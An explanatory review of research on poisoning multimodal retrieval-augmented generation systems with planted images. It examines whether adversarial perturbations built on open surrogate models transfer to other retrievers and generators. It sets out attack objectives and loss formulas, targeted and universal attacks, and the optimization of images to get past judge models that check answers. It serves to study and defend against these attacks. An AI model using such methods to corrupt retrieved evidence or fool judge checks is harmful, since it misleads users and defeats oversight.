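# Do Poisoned Images Transfer to Other Retrievers and Closed Generators?

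## How a multimodal retrieval system is poisoned, and what transfer means

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program answers a question by searching a collection of documents and passing what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Developers use RAG to keep answers current without retraining the model and to reduce invented facts. In multimodal RAG, the collection holds images, or images paired with text, and a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, writes the answer. Multimodal RAG suits product catalogues, encyclopedia pages and scanned company reports.

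The operators of a multimodal retrieval system seldom control everything in its collection. *One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025), which studies systems that store document pages as screenshots, describes two ways an attacker can add an item. An insider can add a file to a company's own store, and an outsider can put one on a public site that the system later crawls. Poisoning means planting an item in the collection so that the system returns it for some question and answers wrongly because of it. Researchers first showed this with text passages and later with images.

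An attacker usually does not know which models the system runs. The system may use an unfamiliar embedding model and a closed generator, which outsiders can reach only through a product or an API. The attacker therefore builds the image using open models, called surrogates, and hopes it transfers, meaning that it works on models not used to build it. How often it transfers depends on what the attacker changed in the image and on which of the system's models differ from the surrogates.

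### From question to answer

Take the question "How many toes does a rooster have?", which appears in Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, a study of photographs edited to show false facts. Suppose the collection holds 30,000 photographs, the largest size they test. Before anyone asks anything, an embedding model (the retriever) turns every photograph into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. When the question arrives, the same model turns the text into a vector of that length. Its training has drawn the vectors of matching texts and images towards each other, so the angle between two vectors serves as a measure of relevance. The usual score is the cosine of that angle:

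cos(q, x) = (q · x) / (‖q‖ ‖x‖)

Here q is the vector of the question and x the vector of an image. The score is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Under the "top-k rule", the retriever returns the k images with the highest scores. The number k is small. Liang and colleagues set it to 1, as do Shereen and colleagues in most of their tests. Some newer retrievers keep many vectors per image and add up the best matches ("late interaction"), which changes the score but not the top-k rule.

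Some systems arrange the search differently. In one of the two pipelines that Liang and colleagues attack, a vision-language model captions each photograph, and the system compares the question with the captions. *POISONED-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) attacks systems in which the user supplies a picture along with the question and each stored item is an image with a text. These systems score each stored item by comparing its image and text with the user's picture and question.

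Many systems add a reranker, a second and slower model that re-scores the retriever's short list. *MM-POISONRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model for this. The system prompts the model to judge whether each of the retriever's five candidates is relevant to the question, then keeps the one or two for which the model gives the highest probability to the word "Yes". Reranking can therefore remove a planted image that the retriever ranked first or move up one that it ranked fourth.

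The generator then receives the question and the remaining images. If the top-ranked photograph shows an ordinary rooster, the generator has good evidence for its answer, but if the rooster has an extra toe, the generator may well report the wrong number of toes.

### The two conditions

A planted image must meet two conditions. The retriever must return it for the question, and the generator, given the image, must produce the answer the attacker wants. Shereen et al. and Liu et al. both take these conditions from PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack on text collections.

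To be retrieved, the planted image must rank in the top k, so with k = 3 it only has to outscore the third-best genuine image. Liu and colleagues set a stricter condition, that it must outscore every genuine item. Their generation condition is that the generator gives the attacker's answer when the planted item is the only evidence. A deployed system with k above 1 also passes genuine images to the generator, and these may contradict the planted one, so an image that meets the generation condition can still fail in such a system.

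One image has to meet both conditions, which can conflict. Shereen and colleagues optimize a weighted sum of a retrieval term and a generation term, and they attribute some of their weaker generation results to failing to balance the two. The task also grows with the number of queries the image must work for. A targeted attack aims at one query or a small group of related ones, while a universal attack aims at every query a user might type.

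### Counting successes

Three rates measure an attack's success, and Liang and colleagues define them most clearly. The retrieval success rate is the share of target queries for which the planted image is among the top k results. The generation success rate is the share for which the generator gives the attacker's answer when the experimenter places the image directly in its context, whether or not the retriever would have found it. The end-to-end success rate, the only one that describes what a user would experience, is the share for which the running system both retrieves the image and gives the attacker's answer.

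Other papers use the same labels for different quantities. Liu and colleagues also report an "ASR-G" (attack success rate for generation), but they measure it after real retrieval, so it is close to an end-to-end rate. Their retrieval figure counts planted items, whereas Liang and colleagues count queries. Liu and colleagues plant five items per query and retrieve three. In one variant of the attack, a filter for duplicate images left only one planted item per query, and the retrieval figure fell to 0.33, as expected when one of three retrieved items is planted. The generator still produced the attacker's answer for 54% of queries on InfoSeek, one of their two datasets. Shereen and colleagues measure generation by the average similarity between the answer and the attacker's text. A value of 1 means a verbatim match, but 0.5 does not mean that half the attacks succeeded, because even different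 answers to the same question resemble each other.

As a baseline, Ha and colleagues paired false captions with blank, noisy or irrelevant pictures. The retriever never returned any of them, but the generator still gave the attacker's answer for 4.8% to 9.6% of the questions, depending on the set-up. Some wrong answers are presumably likely guesses. An end-to-end success rate of 8% on a new model may therefore not reflect any effect of the attack.

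### Invisible changes and visible content

A digital image stores each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255. An embedding model is a mathematical function of those values, and anyone who holds its weights can compute its gradient, which tells how the score would move if a given value rose slightly. A perturbation is a pattern of many tiny changes, each in the direction that helps the attacker. A budget caps them. With the common budget of 8/255, no colour value moves by more than 8 steps out of 255, and the page screenshots that Shereen and colleagues altered in this way look almost the same as the originals. For the retrieval condition, the attacker is looking for a change δ that solves

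maximize cos(E′(q), E′(x + δ)), with every entry of δ between −8/255 and 8/255,

where x is the starting image with its colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and E′ is the surrogate retriever. A similar term, computed on a surrogate generator, pushes towards the attacker's answer.

Transfer is difficult because the formula contains the surrogate E′ instead of the deployed retriever E. The search can exploit any peculiarity of the surrogate's weights. A model with different training data or a different architecture may not share that peculiarity, in which case the pattern is just faint noise to it. Some transfer can be expected because two models that learned similar features may respond to the pattern in similar ways.

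Other attacks rely on visible content. Ha and colleagues have an image generator draw a scene that matches a false caption. Liang and colleagues edit the one detail of a real photograph that determines the answer. Shereen and colleagues ask commercial image generators for a picture that would support the false answer, and the pictures that succeed tend to contain readable text. A person who knows the facts or looks closely can see what is wrong in each case. So can any competent vision-language model, because it was built to recognize objects and read text. Such content should therefore transfer to other models far better than a pixel pattern does, although models differ in how well they count small objects or read small print. The drawback is that a human moderator can notice it too.

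Many attacks combine a false scene with a perturbation. In their stronger variant, Ha and colleagues start with the false scene and then perturb it against the retriever CLIP, a widely used open embedding model. If the resulting image works on another retriever, either the scene or the perturbation could be responsible.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An attacker plants one image for the rooster question, built using an open retriever as a surrogate. The surrogate scores the planted image 0.38 and the best genuine image 0.31, so with k = 1 it returns the planted image. The deployed system uses a different retriever, which scores the planted image 0.24 and the best genuine image 0.29. This retriever returns the genuine image, so the generator never receives the planted one.

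The drop from 0.38 to 0.24 means little by itself, because two retrievers can spread their scores over different ranges. Retrieval depends on how the images rank within each model. The margin was 0.07 in the attacker's favour on the surrogate but is 0.05 against the attacker on the deployed model. The outcome also depends on k. If the system passed three images to the generator and the third-best genuine one scored 0.22, the planted image would be included.

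The next example covers many queries, again with invented rates. On the surrogates, the retriever returns the planted image for 0.9 of the queries, and the generator gives the attacker's answer for 0.8 of them when it has the image, so the attack succeeds end to end at a rate of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. After both models change, the rates are 0.3 and 0.4, and the attack succeeds at a rate of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The retrieval rate fell to a third of its original value and the generation rate to half, so the end-to-end rate fell to a sixth. If only the retriever had changed, the end-to-end rate would have been 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and if only the generator had, 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. An experiment that changes only one model can therefore make an attack look two or three times as transferable as it is. A reranker adds another step that the image must pass.

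Multiplying the two rates assumes that the attack on the generator succeeds equally often whether or not retrieval works, which may not be true. With rates of 0.3 and 0.4, the end-to-end rate could be anywhere from 0, if no query passes both stages, to 0.3, if every query that passes the first stage also passes the second.

In the results published by Liang and colleagues, the attack's end-to-end success rate is close to the rate at which the planted image is retrieved multiplied by the rate at which the generator, given the image, produces the attacker's answer. One of their pipelines compares questions directly with images, across 30,000 photographs from the COCO dataset. There, the weakest of three retrievers returns the planted image for 66.75% of queries, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives the attacker's answer 69.5% of the time when it receives the image. The product is 46.4%, and the lowest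 end-to-end rate measured for this generator is 46.35%. For the strongest retriever, the product is 58.4% and the measured rate is 58.97%. The product is within one percentage point of the measured rate for all six generators on both photograph collections. For these edited photographs, at least, retrieving the image and producing the attacker's answer from it behave as nearly independent conditions.

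### Four experiments with one name

Papers in this field use "transfer" or "generalization" for experiments that answer quite different questions.

A strict test of transfer is to build the poisoned image on one or more surrogate models and run it, unchanged, on a model that was not among them. Shereen and colleagues call transfer complete when both the retriever and the generator are new, and component-wise when only one of them is. When they build on several surrogates at once (a surrogate ensemble) and test on models left out of it, they call the setting an out-set ensemble. Ha and colleagues run a strict test by perturbing images against CLIP and trying them on two other retrievers, OpenCLIP and SigLIP.

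In a second kind of experiment, which Shereen and colleagues distinguish as "in-set ensemble", the target is a member of the ensemble. Success shows that one image can work against several models at once. This matters to a defender whose system runs a popular open retriever, because an attacker would be likely to include that retriever in the ensemble. The result is not evidence about closed models, which cannot be members because the attacker cannot compute their gradients.

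Liu and colleagues compare their attack across three retrievers as a test of transferability. The version that perturbs the image has retrieval figures of 0.97, 0.90 and 0.80. They probably optimized fresh images for each retriever, though they do not say so outright. This version of the attack assumes full access to the retriever, and they suggest that the lower figures arise because the best attack settings vary between retrievers. If so, the figures measure how vulnerable each retriever is to someone who has its weights, and the comparison does not show whether an image made for one retriever would work on another.

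Finally, some attacks use no surrogate gradients, so there is no source model to transfer from. These include the edited photographs of Liang and colleagues, the images that Shereen and colleagues obtained by prompting, and the other version of the attack by Liu and colleagues. That version plants an exact copy of the user's own picture next to a false text and reaches retrieval figures of 0.98 to 1.00 on the same three retrievers. The success of these attacks across many models is worrying for a defender, but it is evidence about content that all the models respond to and cannot support a claim that perturbations transfer. Liang and colleagues did, however, use a vision-language model, Gemma 4 31B, to check that each edited photograph supports the false answer, and they discarded the candidates that failed, about 27%. Their success rates therefore refer only to images that one model had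 already accepted.

### Why an unperturbed control is needed

A perturbed image of a false scene may reach the top of the list on an unseen retriever because the pixel pattern transferred, or simply because the picture is on topic. To tell which, the experimenter has to plant the same image without its perturbation and run the same test. In the earlier example with invented scores, suppose the unperturbed image gets 0.27 on the surrogate and 0.23 on the deployed retriever. The perturbation then added 0.11 on the surrogate but only 0.01 on the deployed retriever, so it hardly transferred, and nearly all of the 0.24 on the deployed retriever comes from the visible picture.

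The visible content of a poisoned image can get it retrieved even without an adversarial perturbation. Ha and colleagues planted images of false scenes both with and without the perturbation. On MultimodalQA, a set of questions about images, CLIP, without a reranker, retrieved the unperturbed version for 36.0% of questions and the perturbed one for 88.8%. The perturbation therefore added about 53 percentage points on the model it was built for. On any other retriever, the attacker's baseline is the rate at which that retriever returns the unperturbed image, which may already be high.

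Text can do the same work as the picture. Liu and colleagues put the user's question at the start of the planted text, and their ablations, in which they remove one ingredient at a time, can be combined with one of their baselines into a full comparison. These are the retrieval figures on InfoSeek, with a perturbation budget of 32/255:

| Planted pair | Unperturbed image | Perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
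| Text without the user's question | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Text that begins with the user's question | 0.31 | 0.97 |

The perturbation adds 0.41 in one row and 0.66 in the other, so its effect depends on what accompanies it. The pixels account for only part of the 0.97, since the repeated question alone raises the figure from almost nothing to 0.31.

The control matters less when the starting image is unrelated to the question. Shereen and colleagues start with an arbitrary document page that is irrelevant to every query in their set. A retriever is unlikely to return such a page without the perturbation, so if the altered page reached the top on an unseen retriever, the perturbation would be the likely cause.

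## A perturbed document page tested on models it was not built for

Shereen and colleagues start from a page that is irrelevant to every query, so their experiment comes close to testing the perturbation alone. The June 2025 version of their paper includes a full set of cross-model tests, in which the perturbation almost never transferred. They revised the paper that November, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2026.

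### One page and two objectives

The experiment uses two collections of page screenshots from ViDoRe, a benchmark for searching documents by their appearance. One has 1,000 pages about artificial intelligence and 100 questions, each with exactly one relevant page. The other has 1,538 pages of restaurant companies' sustainability reports and 52 questions, with an average of 2.5 relevant pages each. The attacker adds a single image, which Shereen and colleagues optimize on 80% of the questions and test on the rest. This leaves 20 test questions for the first collection and 11 for the second, so each test question in the first collection accounts for 0.05 of the success rate.

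The attacker in this experiment has a tenth of the pages in the collection and a sample of the kind of questions users will ask, with correct answers. The black-box tests withhold only the identity of the models. A real outsider would often know less, so a failure in these tests is fairly strong evidence against the attack, at least in this form.

The optimization minimizes a sum of two losses:

L = λ_R · L_R + λ_G · L_G

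The retrieval loss L_R measures how far the planted page x′ is from the questions it should answer, compared with all other questions:

L_R = Σ (1 − S(q, x′)) over target questions − Σ (1 − S(q, x′)) over other questions

Here S is the similarity between the vectors of the question and the page. The loss falls when the page moves towards the target questions or away from the others. Moving away from the others keeps a targeted attack from being retrieved for those questions, where it would attract attention. The generation loss L_G is a cross-entropy, which is small when the generator assigns a high probability to the wanted answer. The wanted answer is the attacker's for a target question and the correct one for any other question. In a universal attack every question is a target, so the second sum in L_R disappears and the wanted answer is always the refusal "I will not reply to you!" Shereen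 and colleagues weight retrieval twice as heavily as generation and cap the change at 8/255.

Shereen and colleagues test three retrievers and two generators, all of them open models. CLIP-L, the large version of CLIP, has 0.4 billion parameters and predates the current interest in searching page screenshots. GME-Qwen2-VL-2B (GME for short) has 2.2 billion and is a vision-language model fine-tuned for several retrieval tasks, including document search. ColPali has 3 billion and specializes in document pages. The two generators, SmolVLM and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, are small, with 2.2 and 3.75 billion parameters. Shereen and colleagues say that limited computing power kept them from testing very large models. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about closed generators. If a pattern does not carry over from one small open model to another, there is little reason to expect it to work on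 a large closed one.

### Results on the models used to build the image

When the attacker knows both models, the universal attack succeeds against CLIP-L but fails against the two newer retrievers. The rates are for the artificial intelligence collection. Where two rates are given, they are for two images, one for each generator.

| Retriever | Relevant page ranked first, before the attack | Universal image ranked first | Universal image in the top five |
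|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GME | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.25 and 0.35 |
| ColPali | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The first column matters for judging the practical risk because it shows that CLIP-L, the one retriever that the universal image defeats completely, finds the right page for only about one question in five. Even without an attack, it is a poor choice for a document system and the retriever an operator has least reason to use. On the sustainability reports, the attack is weaker even against CLIP-L, which ranks the planted page first for 7 of the 11 test questions with one generator in the optimization and 8 of 11 with the other. GME and ColPali never rank it first there either.

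The generators are much less resistant. When the experimenters place the universal image directly in the context, both models repeat the refusal word for word for every test question in five of the six pairings of retriever and generator. The exception is the image built on ColPali and SmolVLM, which produces the refusal for 5% of questions.

The targeted attack aims at one question, the first in the dataset, with a false answer written by OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o. On the artificial intelligence collection, it succeeds in all six pairings. Each retriever ranks the planted page first for the target question and for none of the others, and the generator's answer is nearly identical to the false one, with a similarity of at least 0.979. On the sustainability reports, retrieval again succeeds in all six pairings, but generation fails in three, where the similarity to the false answer is between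 0.04 and 0.21. Two of these three failures involve ColPali.

Between these two extremes, Shereen and colleagues test five related questions that share one false answer, with SmolVLM as the generator. CLIP-L and ColPali return the planted page for all five questions, and GME returns it for three. SmolVLM gives the wanted answer when the image was built with CLIP-L or GME, but not with ColPali, where the similarity is only 0.098. Apparently, an image can score well with ColPali or steer SmolVLM, but it is hard to optimize for both within the same pixel budget.

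### Changing the models

The cross-model tests take the six universal images from the artificial intelligence collection and run each one, unchanged, on the five pairings of retriever and generator it was not built for. In 24 of these 30 tests, the retriever differs from the one the image was built for, and it never ranks the image first. In four of those 24 tests, the retriever places the image in its top five for one question in 20, and in the rest it never does.

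The evidence against universal transfer in retrieval comes mainly from four of these tests, in which the success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.00 with 20 questions each. These tests used the two images built on CLIP-L, each tried on two new retrievers. The images built on GME and ColPali had already failed to rank first on their own retrievers, so testing them on others adds little evidence. The true success rate on the new retrievers could still be above zero, since a rate of 14% would produce no successes in 20 questions about one time in twenty, but the results rule out a rate close to that on CLIP-L.

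The generation column of the same table gives the similarity between the answer and the refusal. When only the retriever changes, the similarity remains 1.000, except for the image that had already failed to steer SmolVLM. When the generator changes, the similarity falls to between −0.033 and −0.001 in all 18 tests, which is the level for unrelated texts. An image that makes SmolVLM refuse every question does not have this effect on Qwen2.5-VL, and the reverse also holds.

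The first half of that pattern does not show transfer, because Shereen and colleagues measure generation here with the planted page placed directly in the context. The retriever plays no part, so the same image goes into the same generator and produces the same answer. Only the change of generator tests transfer, and the perturbation fails that test.

Changing only the generator leaves a system partly exposed if the attacker has guessed that its retriever is CLIP-L. The retriever still returns the planted page first for every test question, so with k = 1 the generator gets an irrelevant page instead of evidence. The new generator will not refuse on the attacker's command, but it has to answer from what it learned in training. In the original attack on CLIP-L, the share of questions for which the retriever put a relevant page first fell from 0.21 to 0.02 or 0.01. With k = 5, the share with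 a relevant page among the five fell only from 0.44 to 0.43, because the planted page takes just one place.

### An inconsistency in the single-query results

The corresponding table for the targeted attack shows a retrieval rate of 0.000 at k = 1 in all 30 tests, including the six in which only the generator was new. Those six results contradict the white-box results, where the same retrievers always ranked the planted page first for the target question. Replacing the generator cannot change the ranking, because the retriever scores the pages before the generator runs. In the universal table, as expected, the rates match the white-box rates exactly whenever the retriever stays the same.

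Most entries in the k = 5 column are 0.000, but three are 0.050. An attack on one question can only have a retrieval rate of 0 or 1, whereas one question out of 20 would give 0.050. The columns may therefore contain the rate for test questions that the attack did not target, which should be near zero when a targeted attack succeeds. This is a conjecture, and an error in the evaluation code could have produced the same numbers. In either case, the zeros are not evidence that a page perturbed for one question fails on a new retriever. Shereen and colleagues describe the targeted attack as lacking transfer, much like the universal one, but this table does not establish that for retrieval.

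The later abstract is worded more narrowly. In it, Shereen and colleagues call these systems vulnerable in both settings but claim robustness to black-box attacks only "in the universal setting". They also list prompting image-generating models among the attack methods, so a black-box attack could succeed on single questions without any perturbation.

The generation column of the targeted table is easier to interpret. With the generator unchanged, the similarity to the false answer is 0.998 or more. With a new generator it falls to between 0.37 and 0.60. These values don't necessarily indicate partial success, because answers to the same question resemble each other whether they are right or wrong. In the universal experiments, when a generator received an ineffective planted picture, its answers had a similarity of 0.51 to 0.55 to the correct ones. A similarity of about 0.5 to the false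 answer is thus roughly what an untouched generator might produce. Confirming this would require the similarity between the false answer and the new generator's reply to an unperturbed page, which the table does not include.

### Why the newer retrievers resist a universal image

Shereen and colleagues attribute the difference between CLIP-L and the newer retrievers to the modality gap, the tendency of some embedding models to place texts and images in separate regions of their vector space even though training draws matching pairs together. To look for the gap, they projected the question and page vectors of 100 samples from the artificial intelligence collection onto a plane with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. For CLIP-L, questions and pages form separate clusters. For GME and ColPali, they mix, and most questions lie next to the page that answers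 them.

The gap between questions and pages in CLIP-L's embedding space helps the attacker. Every genuine page is some distance from every question, so an image moved from the page cluster into the question cluster is closer to all the questions than any genuine page is. The plots of CLIP-L show the planted images among the questions. In the other two models, no single region contains the questions and excludes the pages, so no one point is close to all the questions.

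For retrievers such as CLIP-L and GME, which keep one vector per page, the more a set of questions varies, the harder it is for one planted page to score highly on all of them. Let q₁ to qₙ be question vectors of length 1 and m their average. A planted page with a vector x, also of length 1, has an average score of x · m over the n questions, which is at most ‖m‖, the length of m. If the questions all point in nearly the same direction, ‖m‖ is close to 1 and one page can score highly on every question. If they are perpendicular to each other, ‖m‖ is 1/√n, which is 0.45 for five questions, 0.22 for twenty and 0.10 for a hundred. Real questions about one subject are somewhere between these cases. For a single question the bound is 1, so it does not limit an attack on one question. The results for GME follow this order. It ranks the planted page first for the one target question, for three of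 five related ones and for none when the attack is universal.

Shereen and colleagues say only that the clustering "might explain" why CLIP-L is so easy to attack, and their evidence is a comparison of three models that also differ in size, training data and purpose. Projecting vectors onto a plane can distort distances, and ColPali's vectors could be plotted only with a special distance, a symmetrized version of its score. More importantly for transfer, the modality gap explains why nobody could build a universal image for GME or ColPali, even with full access to them. It explains less well why an image built for CLIP-L does nothing to GME. The gap may be part of the reason, since the perturbation pushes the page toward a question cluster in CLIP-L's space but toward nothing in particular in GME's. But the optimization can also exploit quirks of CLIP-L's weights, and the experiment does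 not separate the two causes.

ColPali has a further possible defence in the way it scores pages. Like other late-interaction retrievers, it keeps one vector for each token of the question (a word or part of a word) and many vectors for each page, roughly one for each small patch of the picture. Its score, called MaxSim, is

score(Q, I) = Σᵢ maxⱼ ⟨Eᵢ, Fⱼ⟩

where Eᵢ is the vector of the i-th question token, Fⱼ is the vector of the j-th patch and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. For each token the retriever finds the patch that matches it best, and it adds up these best matches. A planted page must then contain, for every token of a question, a patch that matches about as well as the best patches on the genuine page. To win on every question it would need such patches for the vocabulary of the whole question set. The maximum also complicates the attacker's search, because a small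 change in a patch affects the score only if that patch is already the best match for some token.

To test this, Shereen and colleagues replaced MaxSim with three alternatives and measured how often ColPali ranked the universal image first. The first averages over the patches instead of taking the best one, the second uses a soft version of the maximum, and the third averages the query vectors and the page vectors separately, then compares the two averages by cosine similarity. They also varied whether the model receives a text prompt along with the image. They conclude that the scoring function is "partly responsible" for ColPali's robustness.

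That conclusion is rightly modest. GME uses one vector per page and ordinary cosine similarity, and it never ranked the universal image first either, so MaxSim cannot be the only reason a document retriever resists the attack. The paper also calls the four functions similarity metrics in one sentence and losses in the next. If they served as the ranking rule, the ablation shows that MaxSim makes the ranking harder to manipulate. If they served only as the attacker's objective, it shows that some objectives are easier to optimize than others, and a better-designed attack might do more damage to ColPali than the universal image did.

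*Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. In its tests of retrieval without a generator, a single adversarial screenshot entered the top ten for 26.4% of queries on ColPali and 41.9% on DSE, another retriever for page screenshots. The ColPali rate is compatible with the 10% that Shereen and colleagues measured, because a place in the top ten is easier to reach than one in the top five and the attack methods differ. The difference shows that ColPali's robustness depends on the attack and on k. The abstract reports a separate rate for each retriever and makes no claim about transfer from one to the other.

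### Building on several models at once

Having seen the universal image fail on new models, Shereen and colleagues tried to build one image that works on several. The "2×2" image was optimized against CLIP-L and GME and both generators, and the "3×2" image against all three retrievers and both generators. For the universal attack, adding retrievers made the image worse on the one retriever that had been vulnerable:

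| Retrievers in the optimization | CLIP-L, ranked first | CLIP-L, top five | GME, top five | ColPali, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested retriever alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 and 0.35 | 0.10 |
| CLIP-L and GME | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.25 | not reported |
| CLIP-L, GME and ColPali | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

No version of the universal image ranked first on GME or ColPali, even when it was built for them alone. Including them in the optimization therefore gained nothing, and it removed most of the attack's success on CLIP-L. The budget is fixed at 8/255, and each added retriever further constrains the same pixels.

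The generators were easier to combine. Placed directly in the context, the 2×2 image made both repeat the refusal for 95% to 100% of the questions. With the 3×2 image, Qwen2.5-VL still did so for 95% to 100%, but SmolVLM did so for only 55% to 60%.

The single-question attack did much better. The 2×2 image ranked first on both CLIP-L and GME and drew the false answer from both generators. The 3×2 image ranked first on CLIP-L and ColPali, and in the top five but not first on GME. With this image, Qwen2.5-VL gave the false answer in every row of the table. SmolVLM gave it in the row for CLIP-L (similarity 1.000) but not in the rows for ColPali (0.048) and GME (0.014). The same image in the same generator should give the same answer whichever retriever the row lists, so unless the rows come from separate runs or separate images, the SmolVLM figures for the 3×2 image are unreliable.

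All of these results are in-set, because every model in the evaluation was also used in the optimization. Testing the 2×2 image on ColPali, which was not used to make it, would have been a simple and strict test of transfer, but the June tables give the image's results only for CLIP-L and GME.

The perturbation budget may also have made transfer look weaker than it could be. Shereen and colleagues chose 8/255 because attacks on CLIP-L and SmolVLM became almost perfect at that budget, and they used it for everything else, including the cross-model tests. A budget that is just sufficient on the source models leaves no margin for a new model on which the pattern works less well. The experiment does not show whether a larger, more visible change would have transferred.

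### Changing the judge or the number of pages

Some systems add a judge, a model that checks the generator's answer before the user sees it. Shereen and colleagues use the same two vision-language models, SmolVLM and Qwen2.5-VL, as judges. The judge decides whether the retrieved page is relevant to the question, and whether the answer is faithful to the page and relevant to the question. A high approval rate means the attack often gets past the check.

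Qwen2.5-VL caught everything. It gave no approval on any of the three questions to ordinary attack images, universal or targeted. The attacker's response is to add the judge's verdict to the loss. With the right judge in the optimization, the attack then passed all three checks every time. With the wrong one it did not, and the figures for SmolVLM as the judge show how little the tuning carried over:

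| Image | Judge in the optimization | Page relevant | Answer faithful | Answer relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | none | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Universal | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Universal | SmolVLM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Targeted | none | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Targeted | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Targeted | SmolVLM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

SmolVLM accepted the page as relevant 75% of the time when the targeted image was tuned against Qwen2.5-VL, but it was already a lenient judge and accepted the page 65% of the time in the control, without tuning against a judge. Over all six comparisons, tuning against the other judge raised the approval rate twice and lowered it four times. In the other direction, Qwen2.5-VL never approved images tuned against SmolVLM except on page relevance, where its approval rate was 5%.

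A judge from a different model family is therefore a useful obstacle to this kind of attack, as long as the attacker does not know which model it is. A system that rejects an answer if it fails any check would have stopped nearly all the mismatched attacks, since their pass rate on answer relevance never exceeded 0.05. How well this works depends on the judge, though. SmolVLM let through a fair share of the untuned images on the two checks that concern the page, so a system relying on those checks alone would have had little protection.

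The attack can fail to control the generator's answer even when every model stays the same, if the number of pages passed to the generator changes. Shereen and colleagues built a universal image for CLIP-L and SmolVLM, assuming the generator would receive one page. The generator repeated the refusal for 95% of questions in that setting, but for none when it received the planted page and four genuine ones. An image built for a single question also lost its effect with five pages, and the similarity to the false answer fell from 1.000 to −0.065. An image optimized with five pages in the context worked at both settings, but an outsider usually cannot see how many pages the system passes and would also have to guess that number.

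Rewording the questions, by contrast, made almost no difference. After Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, paraphrased every question, the universal image still succeeded at both retrieval and generation for 95% of them, and the targeted image was unaffected. The perturbation was optimized on questions phrased in many ways, but with the number of pages and the model fixed, and it fails when either of those changes.

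### How far other work supports the result

The finding has influenced later work, which sometimes states it more strongly than the tables justify. Liang and colleagues write that the reliance on gradients restricts the attack to systems whose models the attacker knows, and they cite a 2026 paper by Alejandro Paredes La Torre, *Adversarial attacks against modern vision-language models*, for the limited transfer of such optimization. The citation gives only general support, because its title refers to vision-language models, which serve as the generator, and not to retrieval.

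The tables support the claim for the generator, at least between two small open models. They also support it for universal retrieval, though mainly through the two images built on CLIP-L. Whether a page that targets one question transfers to a new retriever remains open, because the zeros in the table for that case are unusable. In contrast, Ha and colleagues report that their targeted attack transfers across four retrievers without further optimization, but their images start from an on-topic scene and come with a caption.

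### The picture that needed no optimization

As a baseline, Shereen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to produce an adversarial image without gradients or access to the retriever or generator. In the universal attack, none of the three retrievers ever returned the image in the top five, and neither generator ever gave the refusal. A single image cannot look relevant to every question, and if this one contained a written instruction to refuse, that instruction had no effect.

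For the single target question, all three retrievers ranked GPT-4o's picture first, and none returned it for any other question. The generators' answers had a similarity of 0.79 to 1.00 to the false answer, compared with 0.98 to 1.00 for the perturbed page. The optimization therefore did not improve retrieval beyond what the visible content had already achieved, but it did bring the generators' answers closer to the attacker's exact wording. A reader who checked only whether the answer was wrong might see no difference between the two attacks.

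The perturbed page starts out irrelevant to the question and still looks irrelevant to a person, while GPT-4o's picture is about the question and states or depicts the false answer. A moderator could therefore notice GPT-4o's picture, but the attacker needs only one request to a commercial service to make it.

These results come from one question, so the rate of 1.00 for each retriever means one success in one attempt. Results with more questions suggest that the approach quickly becomes less effective. When the picture had to serve five related questions, CLIP-L and ColPali each returned it for two and GME for one, and SmolVLM's answers did not resemble the intended one. With two questions that each had a different false answer, CLIP-L and GME each returned the picture for one and ColPali for neither. The perturbed page did clearly better in this test on the models it was built for, with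 CLIP-L and ColPali returning it for both questions and GME for one.

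## Transfer in image-text retrieval benchmarks

Experiments on transfer in ordinary image-text retrieval predate those on poisoned pages and found far higher success rates. In the best case, an attack built on one open model defeats more than 80% of searches on models that were not used to build it, whereas the perturbed page of Shereen and colleagues hardly ever reached the top on a new retriever. But the two kinds of attack have different goals. In the older tests, the attacker alters a photograph, usually along with its caption, so that searching with one no longer returns the other first. The attack succeeds regardless of what comes first instead.

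### The benchmark and its measure

The usual datasets are Flickr30k and MSCOCO, which pair each photograph with five captions. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the customary test sets of 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k and 5,000 from MSCOCO. The model ranks all captions for a given photograph (text retrieval) and all photographs for a given caption (image retrieval). Among searches the model got right before the attack, the attack success rate at top k is the share whose correct match no longer ranks in the top k afterward. Most papers emphasize k = 1, so a match that slips from first to second place counts as a full success.

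The first attacks transferred poorly. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) introduced Co-Attack, which alters a photograph and its caption together. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested Co-Attack's altered photographs without the altered captions. Photographs made using the open model ALBEF broke 75.5% of text-retrieval matches on ALBEF itself but only 4.6% on TCL, a model with a similar architecture.

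### Surrogate-specific bias

In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to explain why attacks lose strength on unfamiliar models. Two of the four models they use, ALBEF and TCL, mix image and text features inside the network. The other two, CLIP-ViT and CLIP-CNN, are versions of CLIP and encode images and texts separately. CLIP-ViT uses a transformer as its image encoder, and CLIP-CNN uses a convolutional network.

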